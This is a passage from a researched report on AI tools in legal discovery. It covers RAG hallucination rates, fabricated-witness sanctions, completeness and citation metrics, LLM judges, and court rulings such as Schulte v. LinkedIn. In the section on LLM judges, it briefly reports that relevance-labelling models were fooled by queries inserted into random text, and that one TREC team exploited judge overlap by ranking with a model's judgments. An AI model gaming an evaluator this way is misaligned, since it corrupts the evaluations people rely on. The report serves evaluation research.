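| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
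| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

BM25 with GPT-5 did best overall, but one in five of its answers about the GDPR contained a hallucinated claim. The systems using Llama, a small model from 2024, did worst. On one body of law, nearly half of their answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

The gap between 1.5 percent of claims and 20.1 percent of answers is mostly a matter of length. If each claim has an independent probability *c* of being hallucinated, an answer with M claims contains at least one with probability

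1 − (1 − c)ᴹ

GPT-5's answers about the GDPR averaged 17.9 claims. With *c* at 1.5 percent, the formula gives 24 percent, close to the measured rate. At the same error rate, a case chronology with 60 claims would have about a 60 percent chance of containing at least one hallucinated claim. A vendor that reports only a claim-level rate can therefore make a tool look far safer than it is for someone who needs every claim to be right.

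Most of the affected answers had only one hallucinated claim, which a reader who checks three claims out of 18 will probably miss. But one answer from E5 with GPT-5 contained at least eight hallucinated claims about the GDPR, and another contained at least nine about the civil code.

#### Unsupported and contradicted claims

Das and colleagues also report strict rates, which include only claims that the evidence contradicts. For E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the claim-level rate drops from 5.6 to 1.5 percent, which suggests that most of that system's hallucinated claims were unsupported rather than contradicted. The researchers consider contradicted claims more serious, which is reasonable for a statute because such claims misstate the law. But in a lawsuit, an unsupported claim can be just as harmful. Olsen's invented reply contradicts nothing in the collection, so a strict rate would not include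 it.

The strict rates are also hard to trust because some are higher than the ordinary rates, even though the strict count covers only contradicted claims, which should be a subset of all hallucinated claims. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the answer-level rate is 8.3 percent by the ordinary count and 16.6 percent by the strict one. The software may have compared the claims with different texts for the two counts.

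The researchers had tested the checking software against the legal expert's judgments in their benchmark paper. Among 453 claims about the GDPR, the software found one of the seven real contradictions and raised about 37 false alarms. It was better at identifying unsupported claims, but the expert agreed with only 68 percent of those labels on the GDPR and 53 percent on the civil code. The ordinary rates could therefore also be quite inaccurate, and small differences between systems in the table mean little.

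The benchmark data offer some support for Austin's view that most errors are not fabrications. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, about half of the claims lacked support in the reference answers, but a retrieved chunk supported nearly all of these, leaving only the 1.5 percent without any source. Das and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to misinterpret or overgeneralize relevant passages than to fabricate content. Some of the claims that lacked support in the reference answers may still be correct, since GPT-5 wrote long answers that may have included details the reference answers left out.

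#### Questions with false premises

Some of the questions contained a false assumption. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry, although the GDPR has no such requirement. A good answer rejects the assumption, but many systems accepted it and described how the supposed registry works.

The original set had only 13 such questions. BM25 with GPT-5 did not hallucinate on any of them, while BM25 with Mixtral hallucinated on all five about the civil code. To see whether their results held more widely, Das and colleagues had an outside legal expert write 142 new questions, many with false premises, and used them to test the six systems that did not use Mixtral.

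On the new false-premise questions, BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated in 31 percent of its answers about the GDPR and 32 percent about the civil code, so its earlier perfect score was probably luck. E5 with GPT-4 did best, at 12 and 7 percent, and the worst results were about 54 percent on the GDPR and 55 percent on the civil code. The researchers say the main trends reappeared, and GPT-based systems did have the lowest rates. But BM25 with GPT-5, the best system in the original test, hallucinated in 34 percent of its answers across all the new civil code questions, no better than E5 with Llama.

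Lawyers often ask questions with false premises because they are still finding out what happened. For example, "Why did Olsen refuse to delay the shipment?" assumes that Olsen refused. It is safer to ask first whether Olsen responded at all.

#### What may carry over to discovery

The study tested statutes rather than litigation documents, so its percentages do not apply directly to a discovery tool. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the GDPR, so a claim that goes beyond the retrieved text may still be true. Their training data normally does not include a company's private emails, so anything a model adds to those is a guess. Emails also contain jokes, rumors and conflicting accounts, which give a model more to misinterpret. On the other hand, the models in the study are older than today's best, and a commercial tool may include checks that these eight systems lacked.

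Answer length should have the same effect in discovery, because the effect follows from the arithmetic. False premises probably cause problems there too, since a model can produce an answer based on a false assumption about an email as easily as one about a statute.

### Invented witnesses in *State v. Sandoval*

In September 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court held defense lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt over a brief he had prepared with ChatGPT for a murder appeal. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), Aarons admitted that the brief contained testimony from four "wholly fabricated witnesses", two of them police officers. The brief also attributed false testimony to three other people, including claims about threats and the shooter's clothing, and misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions.

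The court listed the invented witnesses separately from the real witnesses credited with testimony they never gave. Both are invented passages, but the second kind is harder to notice. Checking the witness list will expose an invented police officer, but only the transcript can show that a real witness never gave the testimony.

Aarons told the court that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case documents and expected "a bulletproof summary", according to the Reuters report on KSL, *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*. He filed the brief without verifying it. The court fined him $5,000, referred him to the disciplinary board, struck all the briefs in the appeal and appointed a public defender for his client.

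The case shows that a chatbot can invent passages even when the user supplies the record. It is much weaker evidence about litigation platforms, because ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot and it is unclear from the published accounts how much of the transcript it processed or whether it cited pages. No discovery RAG tool is known to have been involved.

No public report appears to document a discovery platform's question-answering tool inventing a passage and attributing it to a case record. The closest examples are the quotations that general-purpose tools fabricated in Hagar and colleagues' test and the nonexistent bankruptcy rule that came from a legal research tool.

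The absence of reported cases is only weak evidence that discovery tools don't invent passages. eDiscovery Today's *Attorneys Are Blaming Legal AI* (2026) reports Charlotin's estimate that only about 10 percent of the entries in his database name the AI tool involved, most often ChatGPT. Of the 1,333 cases in the database when Austin analyzed it in April 2026, 790 involved only people representing themselves, who are unlikely to have access to a litigation platform. The database also covers only what reaches a court. If a lawyer preparing for a deposition discovers that a tool invented an email, the lawyer deletes the sentence about it and nobody outside the firm hears of the error.

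## Measures of the quality of written answers

An answer with no invented text can still mislead a lawyer if it cites the wrong documents or omits the most important fact. Researchers and developers mainly measure four qualities of an answer. Groundedness is whether the retrieved documents support every claim, and citation support is whether the document cited for a claim supports that claim. Completeness is the share of the necessary facts that the answer contains. Consistency is how much the answer stays the same when someone repeats the question.

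### One answer, four measures

Suppose the collection contains Reyes's email about the leaking valves and a lab report showing that the cheaper rubber cracked at −20 °C. Olsen received the report two days before the Denver shipment left. A lawyer asks what Olsen knew about the seal before the shipment. The search retrieves the email and the minutes of a budget meeting but misses the lab report, and the tool writes a four-sentence answer.

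| Sentence | Cited document | Supported by the retrieved documents? | Supported by the cited document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes told Olsen that two of forty valves had leaked. | Reyes's email | Yes | Fully (1) |
| She added that Priya thought the seal would fail in cold weather. | Reyes's email | No: it *could* fail, with the cheaper rubber | Partly (0.5) |
| She asked him to delay the shipment until a retest. | Budget minutes | Yes | No (0) |
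| Olsen refused. | None | No | No citation (0) |

The retrieved documents support two of the four claims, so 50 percent of the claims are grounded. The answer as a whole fails under the strict definition, which requires every claim to be supported.

For citations, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, give full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0:

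citation precision = total support ÷ number of citations = 1.5 ÷ 3 = 50%

citation recall = total support ÷ number of sentences = 1.5 ÷ 4 = 37.5%

To score completeness, someone who knows the documents first lists the facts a good answer must contain. Here there are five: the leaks, Priya's concern, the request for a delay, the cracking at −20 °C, and the date Olsen received the lab report. The answer fully states two, the leaks and the request, so its completeness is 40 percent. The distorted version of Priya's concern gets no credit under strict scoring.

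Consistency has no standard formula. One option is to compare the facts in two answers using the same overlap measure used to compare two reviewers. If a second run mentions the leaks, the request and the cracking, the two answers share two of three facts, an overlap of 67 percent. A tool could score 100 percent even if it missed the lab report every time.

An answer can score well on some of these measures and badly on another. If the tool had written only the first sentence, every claim would be grounded and every citation correct, but completeness would be 20 percent. Removing the link to the budget minutes would raise citation precision to 75 percent without improving the answer. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removed unsupported citations in this way. In the team's own tests, citation precision rose from 73 to 93 percent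 and recall stayed at 73 percent. In the answers the team submitted, 24 percent of the sentences had no citation.

### Fact lists at TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, scores completeness against such lists. Its 2025 track on RAG gave research teams 105 questions, each two or three sentences long, and allowed up to 400 words per answer. For 22 of the questions, language models extracted candidate facts from relevant passages, and the institute's assessors corrected the lists. Each fact was either "vital", meaning that a full answer needs it, or merely "okay". The assessors then read the answers and decided whether each one stated each fact fully, partly or not at all. The main score is

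strict vital score = vital facts fully stated ÷ all vital facts

The highest score under this fully manual procedure was 39 percent. The same system covered 70 percent of the subtopics, a higher figure because a subtopic counts as covered once the answer fully states one fact about it. An answer can therefore cover most subtopics and still omit most of the essential facts.

The system with the best citations had the worst completeness. Assessors gave its citations 84 percent for support, but its answers contained only 6 percent of the vital facts. The most complete system scored 36 percent for citation support. (The citation scores cover 17 questions.)

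In 2026 the track allowed answers of up to 1,024 words and used a new collection of more than 500 million documents. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, report these strict vital scores for the whole track:

| How the organizers obtained the fact list | Questions | Best system | Median system |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote down what they expected in a good answer | 17 | 89.2% | 71.6% |
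| People wrote it from documents | 25 | 72.9% | 48.8% |
| Software generated it | 25 | 66.6% | 15.5% |

The last two rows cover the same 25 questions, so the median fell from 49 to 16 percent only because the list changed. The best possible score in the second row was 92 percent, because two of the lists written by people contained no vital facts. A completeness score therefore means little unless the reader knows who wrote the list and from what sources. In discovery, if a lawyer compiled the list from the tool's search results, the list would omit the lab report and the answer's score would rise from 40 to 67 percent.

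Longer answers also tended to score higher, especially against the software's lists, where the average correlation between length and score was 0.72. Human readers did not always prefer the answer with more facts. Zendel and colleagues entered two systems in a test where people compared answers side by side. On 13 of the first 17 questions, readers favored the system that covered slightly fewer vital facts overall (85 against 89 percent). On a question about school safety, that system's answer contained 25 percent of the vital facts and won 13 of 14 comparisons with other systems, while the fuller answer contained 75 percent and won 6 of 14.

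The favored system wrote shorter, plainer reports, although the researchers could not show that this was why readers preferred it. In a second round, readers made their own fact lists before comparing the answers, and they leaned toward the system with fuller reports. That difference could be due to chance, and the two rounds also used different questions. Still, a lawyer should not assume that an answer is complete because it is clear and convincing.

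### Relativity's account of its tests

No litigation platform appears to publish scores of this kind. Relativity has published the most detailed description of how it tests a question-answering tool. In *Built to Be Questioned*, Bryant, a manager at Relativity, writes that former litigators and applied scientists designed more than a dozen checks for answers from the tool, Assist.

Many of the checks concern errors that would worry lawyers. Some test whether an answer makes a firm denial vague, omits the conditions on a finding, or makes a claim about a subject when the documents contain nothing on it. Others test whether it confuses people with similar names, the author of a message with the person who forwarded it, or the date a message was sent with the date it was received. Four checks cover citations, including whether each citation supports its particular claim.

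Evaluators must support each judgment with a verbatim excerpt from the documents, and a single wrong attribution in an answer counts as a critical error, however good the rest is. The answer about Olsen would fail under these rules. Relativity also measures consistency across repeated runs and repeats all the tests before releasing any change to the tool.

This is the company's own account, and Bryant reports no results, such as a pass rate, the number of critical errors or a consistency figure. Bryant also does not say whether the evaluators are people or language models. The size of the tests is unclear. The article describes dozens of scenarios, each with hundreds of variations. Two dozen scenarios with 200 variations each would make 4,800 questions, but the article gives a total of "well over a thousand" evaluation points.

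Even bare counts of critical errors and answers checked would be informative. If Relativity reported no critical errors in 1,000 independent answers, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 0.3 percent. A lawyer who knows only that the company looks for critical errors cannot put any upper limit on how often they happen.

The completeness checks test only whether the answer covers every part of the question and includes the important material *from the retrieved documents*, so they would not detect the missing lab report. A single document is harder to find in a larger collection, and an Assist index can hold 300,000 documents, while the real litigation collections in the tests contained tens of thousands.

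### Do precision and recall apply to an assistant?

Bryant argues that the usual measures of document review do not suit a tool like Assist:

1. Precision and recall compare decisions about a defined collection with known right answers.
2. Assist writes answers instead, so there is no single right answer and no fixed set of retrieved documents to score.
3. No exhaustively labeled collection of realistic size exists for such a test.
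4. Even if one existed, neither number would reveal a reversed attribution or a missing exception.
5. The failures that matter in Assist are failures of interpretation, faithfulness and reasoning, not of retrieval.
6. So Assist needs checks on its written answers instead of precision and recall.

Bryant is right that neither number measures the wording of an answer. A search could retrieve every relevant document and the model could still wrongly write that Olsen refused. This is a good reason to add checks on the text, but not to stop measuring the search.

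The search behind an answer can be scored even though the prose has no single correct version. Evaluators can compare the documents the tool retrieves for each question with documents that people have labeled. TREC did this for 46 sets of search results in 2025. The highest recall was about 24 percent, partly because each system could submit only 100 passages per question. In 2026 each system decided how many to submit. Irankhah and colleagues' system submitted 57.5 on average, with a precision of 45.5 percent and a recall of 11.8 percent.

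The test also doesn't require a fully labeled collection. Lawyers already estimate recall from random samples, and TREC's assessors label only some of the passages that the competing systems return. Relativity tests Assist partly on synthetic data annotated by experts. If the annotations identify the documents relevant to each question, the company could calculate how many of them Assist retrieves.

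Bryant offers no evidence that retrieval failures matter less than other failures, and the *MExAS* tests of AI agents suggest that they matter more. An answer to the lawyer's question about Olsen fails if it omits the lab report, even if every sentence accurately describes a real email.

However, the 2026 results also show that recall counted in documents can be the wrong target. The 57.5 documents that Irankhah and colleagues' system retrieved were only about 12 percent of the relevant documents, but they contained 91 percent of the listed facts, with "okay" facts counting half. Web pages repeat each other, so a small share of them can contain nearly all the facts. The team's written answers stated only 46 percent of the vital facts. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the answers drew on a slightly different set of documents, but most of the missing facts seem to have been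 lost after retrieval, as one would expect from Bryant's argument.

A better measure for a question-answering tool is therefore the share of listed facts that appear in the retrieved documents. A search then scores higher for finding the only lab report than for finding ten copies of one email. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) includes such a score for the top ten documents. It would suit a lawyer who needs each fact only once to prepare to question Olsen, but not a producing party, which must give its opponent every responsive document, including those that repeat a known fact.

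At the Legalweek conference in 2026, lawyers staged a mock court argument about Relativity's per-document review tool. The former judge Andrew Peck, playing the judge, approved its use based on validation statistics. In *Comment*, the commentator Neil Cameron objects that recall and precision show whether the right documents were produced, but not whether the AI's summaries were faithful or made the right witnesses look important.

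That criticism is somewhat unfair to the mock ruling, because the main question in a production is whether it contains the right documents. But it applies fully to anyone who cites a review tool's 88 percent recall as a reason to trust its chronologies. A chronology can give the wrong date for an email that the tool correctly labeled as responsive.

Cameron also points out that the same prompt can produce a materially different result an hour later, though he gives no measurements. He wants independent, blind tests before lawyers rely on these tools, like those TREC's Legal Track once ran for older review software. He reports Maura Grossman's complaint that the profession has gone straight to deployment.

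### Language models as judges

Checking thousands of answers by hand after every software update would be very expensive, so developers and researchers increasingly use a language model instead. At TREC in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol checked whether each answer contained each listed fact, even when people had written the list.

Researchers usually compare such a judge with people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

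κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three language models checked 45 AI-written answers to legal questions against 341 requirements. On average, an attorney agreed with the attorneys' majority decision 83.4 percent of the time. Chance would have produced about 53 percent agreement, so kappa was 0.64. The three models scored between 0.71 and 0.73. *LexRubric* (2026) reports a lower kappa of 0.59 between a smaller model and three legal experts.

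Models do less well on broader judgments. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) asked people and models to rate analyses of human rights cases from 1 to 5. The three models agreed with each other much more than the people did, but their scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average human score. The people barely agreed with one another about comprehensiveness, so even a perfect judge might have matched their average poorly. The study still shows that models can agree on a score without being right.

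In *BenGER* (2026), which concerns German law exercises, a model's grades were within the range of human disagreement. Measured against the expert who wrote the exercises, the model was an acceptable substitute for a human grader on solutions written by people but not on those written by AI. The sample of reviewers was too small to be conclusive, but the result is relevant to discovery tools because AI writes all their answers. Agreement was highest on criteria with a clear structure, so a vendor would probably get more reliable results by asking a model whether an answer includes the cracking at −20 °C than by asking for a completeness score out of five.

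#### Matching words instead of judging relevance

Testers of a retrieval system can also use a language model to label which documents are relevant. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2024), Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues inserted search queries into passages of random words. GPT-4, given minimal instructions, rated about 26 percent of these passages as perfectly relevant. On real passages, 92 percent of its "not relevant" labels were correct, but only 56 percent of its "relevant" labels were. The newer GPT-4o was much harder to fool, and both models are now old.

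Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, found only a weak link between matching words and false positives, though they could test this on just one small model. Two other models missed relevant documents instead. GPT-4.1 mini recognized only 61 percent of the relevant Wikipedia articles in one collection and 72 percent in another. The researchers also asked models to copy out the relevant passages, as human assessors had done. Between 53 and 62 percent of the text that GPT-4.1 mini selected was relevant. The models struggled most with long documents that contained only a short relevant passage, as email chains and contracts often do.

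Both kinds of error could distort a test of a discovery tool. If the judge accepts documents because they contain the word "valve", the tool's precision will look too high. If it rejects emails that call the fault a "difficulty", those emails will not count as missed, and the tool's recall will look too high.

#### The objection in principle

*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues that a model judging relevance does essentially the same job as a reranker, so its judgments are another ranking and can't validly be used to test one. Suppose a tool's reranker puts the executives' "book club" emails at the bottom because its underlying model doesn't link them to price-fixing. If the same model then supplies the reference judgments, it will label those emails irrelevant, and the test won't show that the tool missed them. To exploit this weakness,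 one TREC team used a model's relevance judgments as the last step of its ranking.

Supporters of AI judges can point out that they rank competing systems in much the same order as people do. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) cites rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of around 0.8 for citation support and 0.73 to 0.90 for fact lists. A tau of 0.8 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 90 percent of all pairs of systems. TREC Auto-Judge, a pilot competition for AI judges, also uses tau to score its entries.

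A model that grades answers can rank systems correctly and still score them all too high. In 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues scored 20 systems twice against the same human-edited lists of facts, once with people and once with a model deciding which facts the answers contained. All 20 systems scored higher with the model, and the best system's score rose from 39 to 48 percent. Inflated scores matter little to a researcher comparing two systems, but a lawyer deciding whether to rely on one tool needs to know how much it misses.

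Agreement on individual passages was also poor. The best automatic relevance labels matched the assessors' labels on 34 percent of passages on a five-point scale, with a kappa of 0.21. Rankings can agree much better because errors on individual passages partly cancel out over many questions.

The choice of judge can change the result. When Zendel and colleagues compared their system with a baseline on the same 20 questions, their system won 17.5 percent of the comparisons with one OpenAI model as judge, 25 percent with another and 45 percent with a third. The order of presentation also mattered. When they compared two of their own systems, one won 38 percent of the decided comparisons when its answer came first and 77 percent when it came second.

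Saha and colleagues conclude that language models can reduce the work of human assessors but cannot replace them. For discovery tools, it is sensible to have a model check every answer and lawyers recheck a random sample of its decisions, including the answers it passed. The lawyers should decide before they read the model's reasons, since those may have swayed the expert in the Redgrave study. Relativity's requirement of verbatim excerpts also helps because ordinary software can confirm that a quotation exists, although excerpts cannot prove that an answer is complete.

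### What opening every citation can reveal

Lawyers who use a discovery tool usually have neither a fact list nor access to the vendor's tests, so their main safeguard is to open the cited documents. This catches most errors in what the answer includes.

| Error in the answer | Does opening the citations reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Invented event or quotation | Yes, if the lawyer treats a claim without support as false until someone finds a source |
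| Real statement, wrong person | Usually, but the lawyer may have to read beyond the cited passage to see who is speaking |
| Overstatement or missing condition | Yes, if the condition is in the same document |
| True claim, wrong citation | Yes, although finding the right document takes another search |
| Claim that another document contradicts | No, unless the answer also cites that document |
| Relevant document left out | No |

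In the example, a careful lawyer would change "would fail" to "could fail with the cheaper rubber", cite Reyes's email for the request for a delay, and delete the sentence about Olsen's refusal. Every remaining claim would then be grounded and every citation correct. Completeness would rise from 40 to 60 percent because the answer would state Priya's concern accurately.

The corrected answer would still suggest that Olsen had heard only one engineer's worry, which a supplier's assurance would seem to settle. In fact, he had a lab report showing that the rubber cracked. The lawyer would not find this report among the documents that the tool retrieved but did not cite, and would need a different search, perhaps for lab reports sent to Olsen in the week before the shipment.

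## Reasonable search: what courts require and what must be disclosed

Olsen's employer has not necessarily broken any rule if its search misses the lab report and the company never hands it over. Judges ask whether the search was reasonable, which depends on the choices the company made, what it knew at the time and what more searching would have cost. Recall measures only the result, so it cannot by itself show whether the search was reasonable.

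### Reasonable inquiry and proportionality

In US federal courts, a lawyer signs each response to a discovery request, and under Rule 26(g) the signature certifies that a reasonable inquiry supports the response. The rule has never required lawyers to read every document in a review, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. A judge can sanction a lawyer who signs without making a reasonable inquiry, but a missed document does not by itself prove that the inquiry was unreasonable.

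Rule 26(b)(1) limits how much searching the other side can demand. The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the amount in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the documents would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. A judge could therefore reasonably refuse to order further searching in a dispute over one late shipment but order it in a lawsuit over deaths that the valve caused, even if recall was the same in both.

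A search can also be unreasonable despite high recall. Suppose the company searches every mailbox except that of the engineer who designed the valve, and finds 95 percent of the responsive documents. The judge would still want to know why the company left that mailbox out.

England's Practice Direction 57AD similarly requires any court-ordered search to be reasonable and proportionate. The duty to disclose known adverse documents is separate and applies even if the court has ordered no search. If the company's own lawyer asks a RAG tool what Olsen knew and the answer cites the lab report, the company knows about the report and must disclose it.

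In *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms* (December 2025), Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, which has its own procedural rules, declined to require or forbid AI review. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of an account by the law firm Burges Salmon, the tribunal said the technology was neither experimental nor generally inappropriate when it assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle a case that complex.

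### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

The leading US decision is an order in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the Northern District of California signed on June 30, 2026. The plaintiffs, LinkedIn Premium subscribers, allege that the company monopolized professional social networking and overcharged them. They objected to how LinkedIn was searching its employees' files.

LinkedIn used Relativity's aiR for Review, which labels every document it receives. The order therefore does not support answering a discovery request with whatever a RAG tool such as Assist or Deep Dive retrieves.

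An interim order on electronic documents in the case already required each side to disclose whether it would use TAR to filter out non-responsive material. On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and told them that aiR would review the documents that matched. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, LinkedIn added that it had used no training set, that aiR was making the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people were checking samples from each category of aiR's answers. The strings left 204,444 documents for aiR to review.

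The plaintiffs asked Beeler to forbid the use of search strings before the AI review, arguing that the strings "artificially reduce[d]" the number of documents that aiR would review. She refused because they had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow and did not claim to have raised concerns when LinkedIn first disclosed the strings. In earlier cases, including *Biomet* (2013) and *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), judges had accepted keyword filtering before TAR.

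The plaintiffs also wanted LinkedIn to run aiR on all the files of the 19 custodians. Two of them alone had about 800 gigabytes of data. Beeler found that processing, hosting and reviewing several terabytes would be a substantial burden. AI makes review cheaper, but the costs of processing and hosting would remain.

Finally, the plaintiffs asked for figures about the review, including elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking aiR's decisions. Beeler refused for two reasons, which eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes at length. First, LinkedIn had already disclosed more than the interim order required. Second, the plaintiffs were seeking "discovery on discovery", meaning information about how an opponent searched rather than about the dispute itself. Judges generally allow this only when the requesting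 party can point to a specific deficiency in what it received. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the review population, which Beeler considered insufficient.

She did order the two sides to discuss the search strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if they could not agree. That discussion may matter more than the figures she refused, because an elusion sample from the 204,444 documents would not show any of the relevant documents that the strings missed. A sample of the documents that matched no string would test the strings directly.

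DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls the order the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. The firm also notes that the plaintiffs never challenged this use of AI. Beeler therefore did not have to decide whether aiR's decisions were accurate enough, and her order does not bind other courts. Another judge could reach a different result after hearing evidence that the tool had performed badly.

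### Do the rules for TAR suffice?

Beeler described aiR as a form of TAR, and several law firms have welcomed that description. The fullest defense of it is in Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), which describes generative AI as another "predictive engine" that lawyers can put into an existing process. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Courts have accepted TAR for more than a decade and have rules for dealing with it.
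2. Like older TAR software, an AI review tool sorts documents into responsive and non-responsive.
3. The work around the software is the same, because lawyers define what they are looking for, prepare the tool, run it and validate the results.
4. A court should judge that process, whichever kind of program makes the predictions.
5. So the rules for TAR suffice for AI review.

Courts broadly agree that a party may use TAR. Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge, approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, and in 2015 he called its acceptability "black letter law" in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*. How much a party must reveal about its use is less settled. Peck acknowledged in *Rio Tinto* that decisions on transparency were split, and a judge in *Winfield v. City of New York* said the same in 2017. If AI review is treated as TAR, a party may therefore use it, but how much the party must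 disclose remains largely unsettled.

The comparison between the two kinds of software also has limits. In *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) observe that TAR traditionally selects documents for a lawyer, who then decides whether they are responsive. At LinkedIn, aiR made that decision. But older TAR systems also excluded documents that no lawyer had read, so machine decisions are not entirely new. Requiring a lawyer's approval does not necessarily protect the requesting party either, since reviewers may reject responsive documents, as they did in the Redgrave study.

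More seriously, the tools differ in how lawyers prepare them. Arnold & Porter list "training the model" among the steps that stay the same, but LinkedIn used no training set. Lawyers train a TAR classifier by marking documents, and an opponent who sees some of those documents can tell whether the lawyers understood the request too narrowly. With aiR, lawyers put their understanding of the request in a written prompt.

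A rule that gives the requesting party access to training documents would therefore give it nothing in an AI review unless courts extended the rule to prompts. Berman and colleagues regard this as an open question and advise lawyers to label prompts as attorney work product. Prompts are reasonably comparable to the written instructions that lawyers give human reviewers, which are generally protected. But if courts accept that comparison, the requesting party could learn less about an AI review than about a TAR review, even though the same rules are supposed to apply to both.

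The argument that courts can ignore how the software works depends heavily on validation. A judge need not care whether a classifier or a language model made the predictions if a sound sample would expose a bad result. But the plaintiffs in *Schulte* could not see the results of LinkedIn's checks. They had to trust that LinkedIn had drawn a suitable sample, that the reviewers recognized responsive documents, and that LinkedIn would correct any problem they found.

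The argument also doesn't extend to question-answering tools, because a party that used one to find documents for production would still need a decision on the documents the tool never retrieved.

### Showing a deficiency without the figures

The requesting party may need the figures to discover a deficiency in the search, but it must identify a specific deficiency before it can obtain them. Only the producing party holds the discarded documents needed to estimate elusion. Even that party can misjudge its own search, as happened in Redgrave's managed review, where the quality check wrongly implied 100 percent recall.

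Producing parties respond that they know their own files and are usually best placed to decide how to search them, as Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) argue in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*. Producing parties also argue that information about the search usually does not help decide the lawsuit. If suspicion were enough to justify an audit, they say, almost any requesting party could demand one, and a lawsuit over LinkedIn's prices could turn into a dispute about its software. They add that lawyers who rely on manual review or keywords often report no error rate, so demanding one only from AI users could discourage lawyers from adopting a better method.

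These answers are stronger objections to a full audit than to a request for a few numbers. LinkedIn was already having people check samples from each category. If that work produced an elusion estimate, LinkedIn could have shared it with little effort. But an elusion figure means little by itself, so the plaintiffs would have had good reason to ask about the discard set, the sample and the people who read it. Each of those questions could have led to another dispute, which judges are trying to avoid.

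A requesting party can sometimes look for gaps in a production. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the production with outside records and checking for missing custodians and parts of email threads. For example, the plaintiffs in the valve case could ask the rubber supplier for its correspondence with Olsen's company. If the supplier provides 20 responsive emails that the company should also have, and the company produced 15 of them, its estimated recall for such emails is 75 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 51 to 91 percent, so this would not prove the search was poor. If the company produced only 6, the estimate would be 30 percent, with an interval from about 12 to 54 percent.

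That would be much better evidence of a deficiency than the size of a review population, but it has limits. Emails with a supplier may be easier to find than internal ones, and the company may have legitimately deleted some of the supplier emails before the lawsuit. It also works only where someone outside the company has copies, so no supplier could provide the engineers' messages to each other.

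### When courts order more, and when parties agree to it

Other judges have required more openness. In the 2025 *In re Uber* litigation, the judge ordered the company to validate its review by the method from the chicken case, under which the requesting party also receives the results.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, a court in the same district as *Schulte* ordered Uber on July 2, 2026, to produce a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive. According to Berman and colleagues, the court did so because the commission had objected to the scope of Uber's production and the sample would provide insight into how Uber had trained its TAR software.

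These rulings are compatible with *Schulte*. Beeler applied an interim order that required the parties to disclose only their use of TAR, and the plaintiffs had not shown what was wrong with the production. But a requesting party cannot count on persuading a judge to order more disclosure later. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties that want performance figures to write specific disclosure requirements into the protocol before discovery begins.

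The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* went further by agreeing to a protocol that treats generative AI as a separate category of document review, with its own disclosure rules and validation calculations. A party that uses AI to decide what to produce must also disclose its prompts. Kelly Twigger, who runs the case-law service Minerva26, describes the agreement in ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) as the first protocol of its kind that she has seen. She said on her podcast that when she read the terms, she thought she would never agree to any of them.

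Her reaction is understandable for a producing party, since the prompts may reveal how its lawyers see the case. A less intrusive agreement could keep the prompts private but require disclosure of the results of a blind sample, the size of each group, and the number of responsive documents found in it. The requesting party could then calculate recall and its confidence interval. To cover the loss that worried the plaintiffs in *Schulte*, the sample would have to include documents that the search strings removed.

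Most of the published commentary on *Schulte* comes from software vendors and from large law firms, many of which represent producing parties. Their advice is useful to a company deciding whether it may use AI review, but it includes little about how often such reviews miss evidence, and the order contains no accuracy figures.

### The expert who used AI as a sieve

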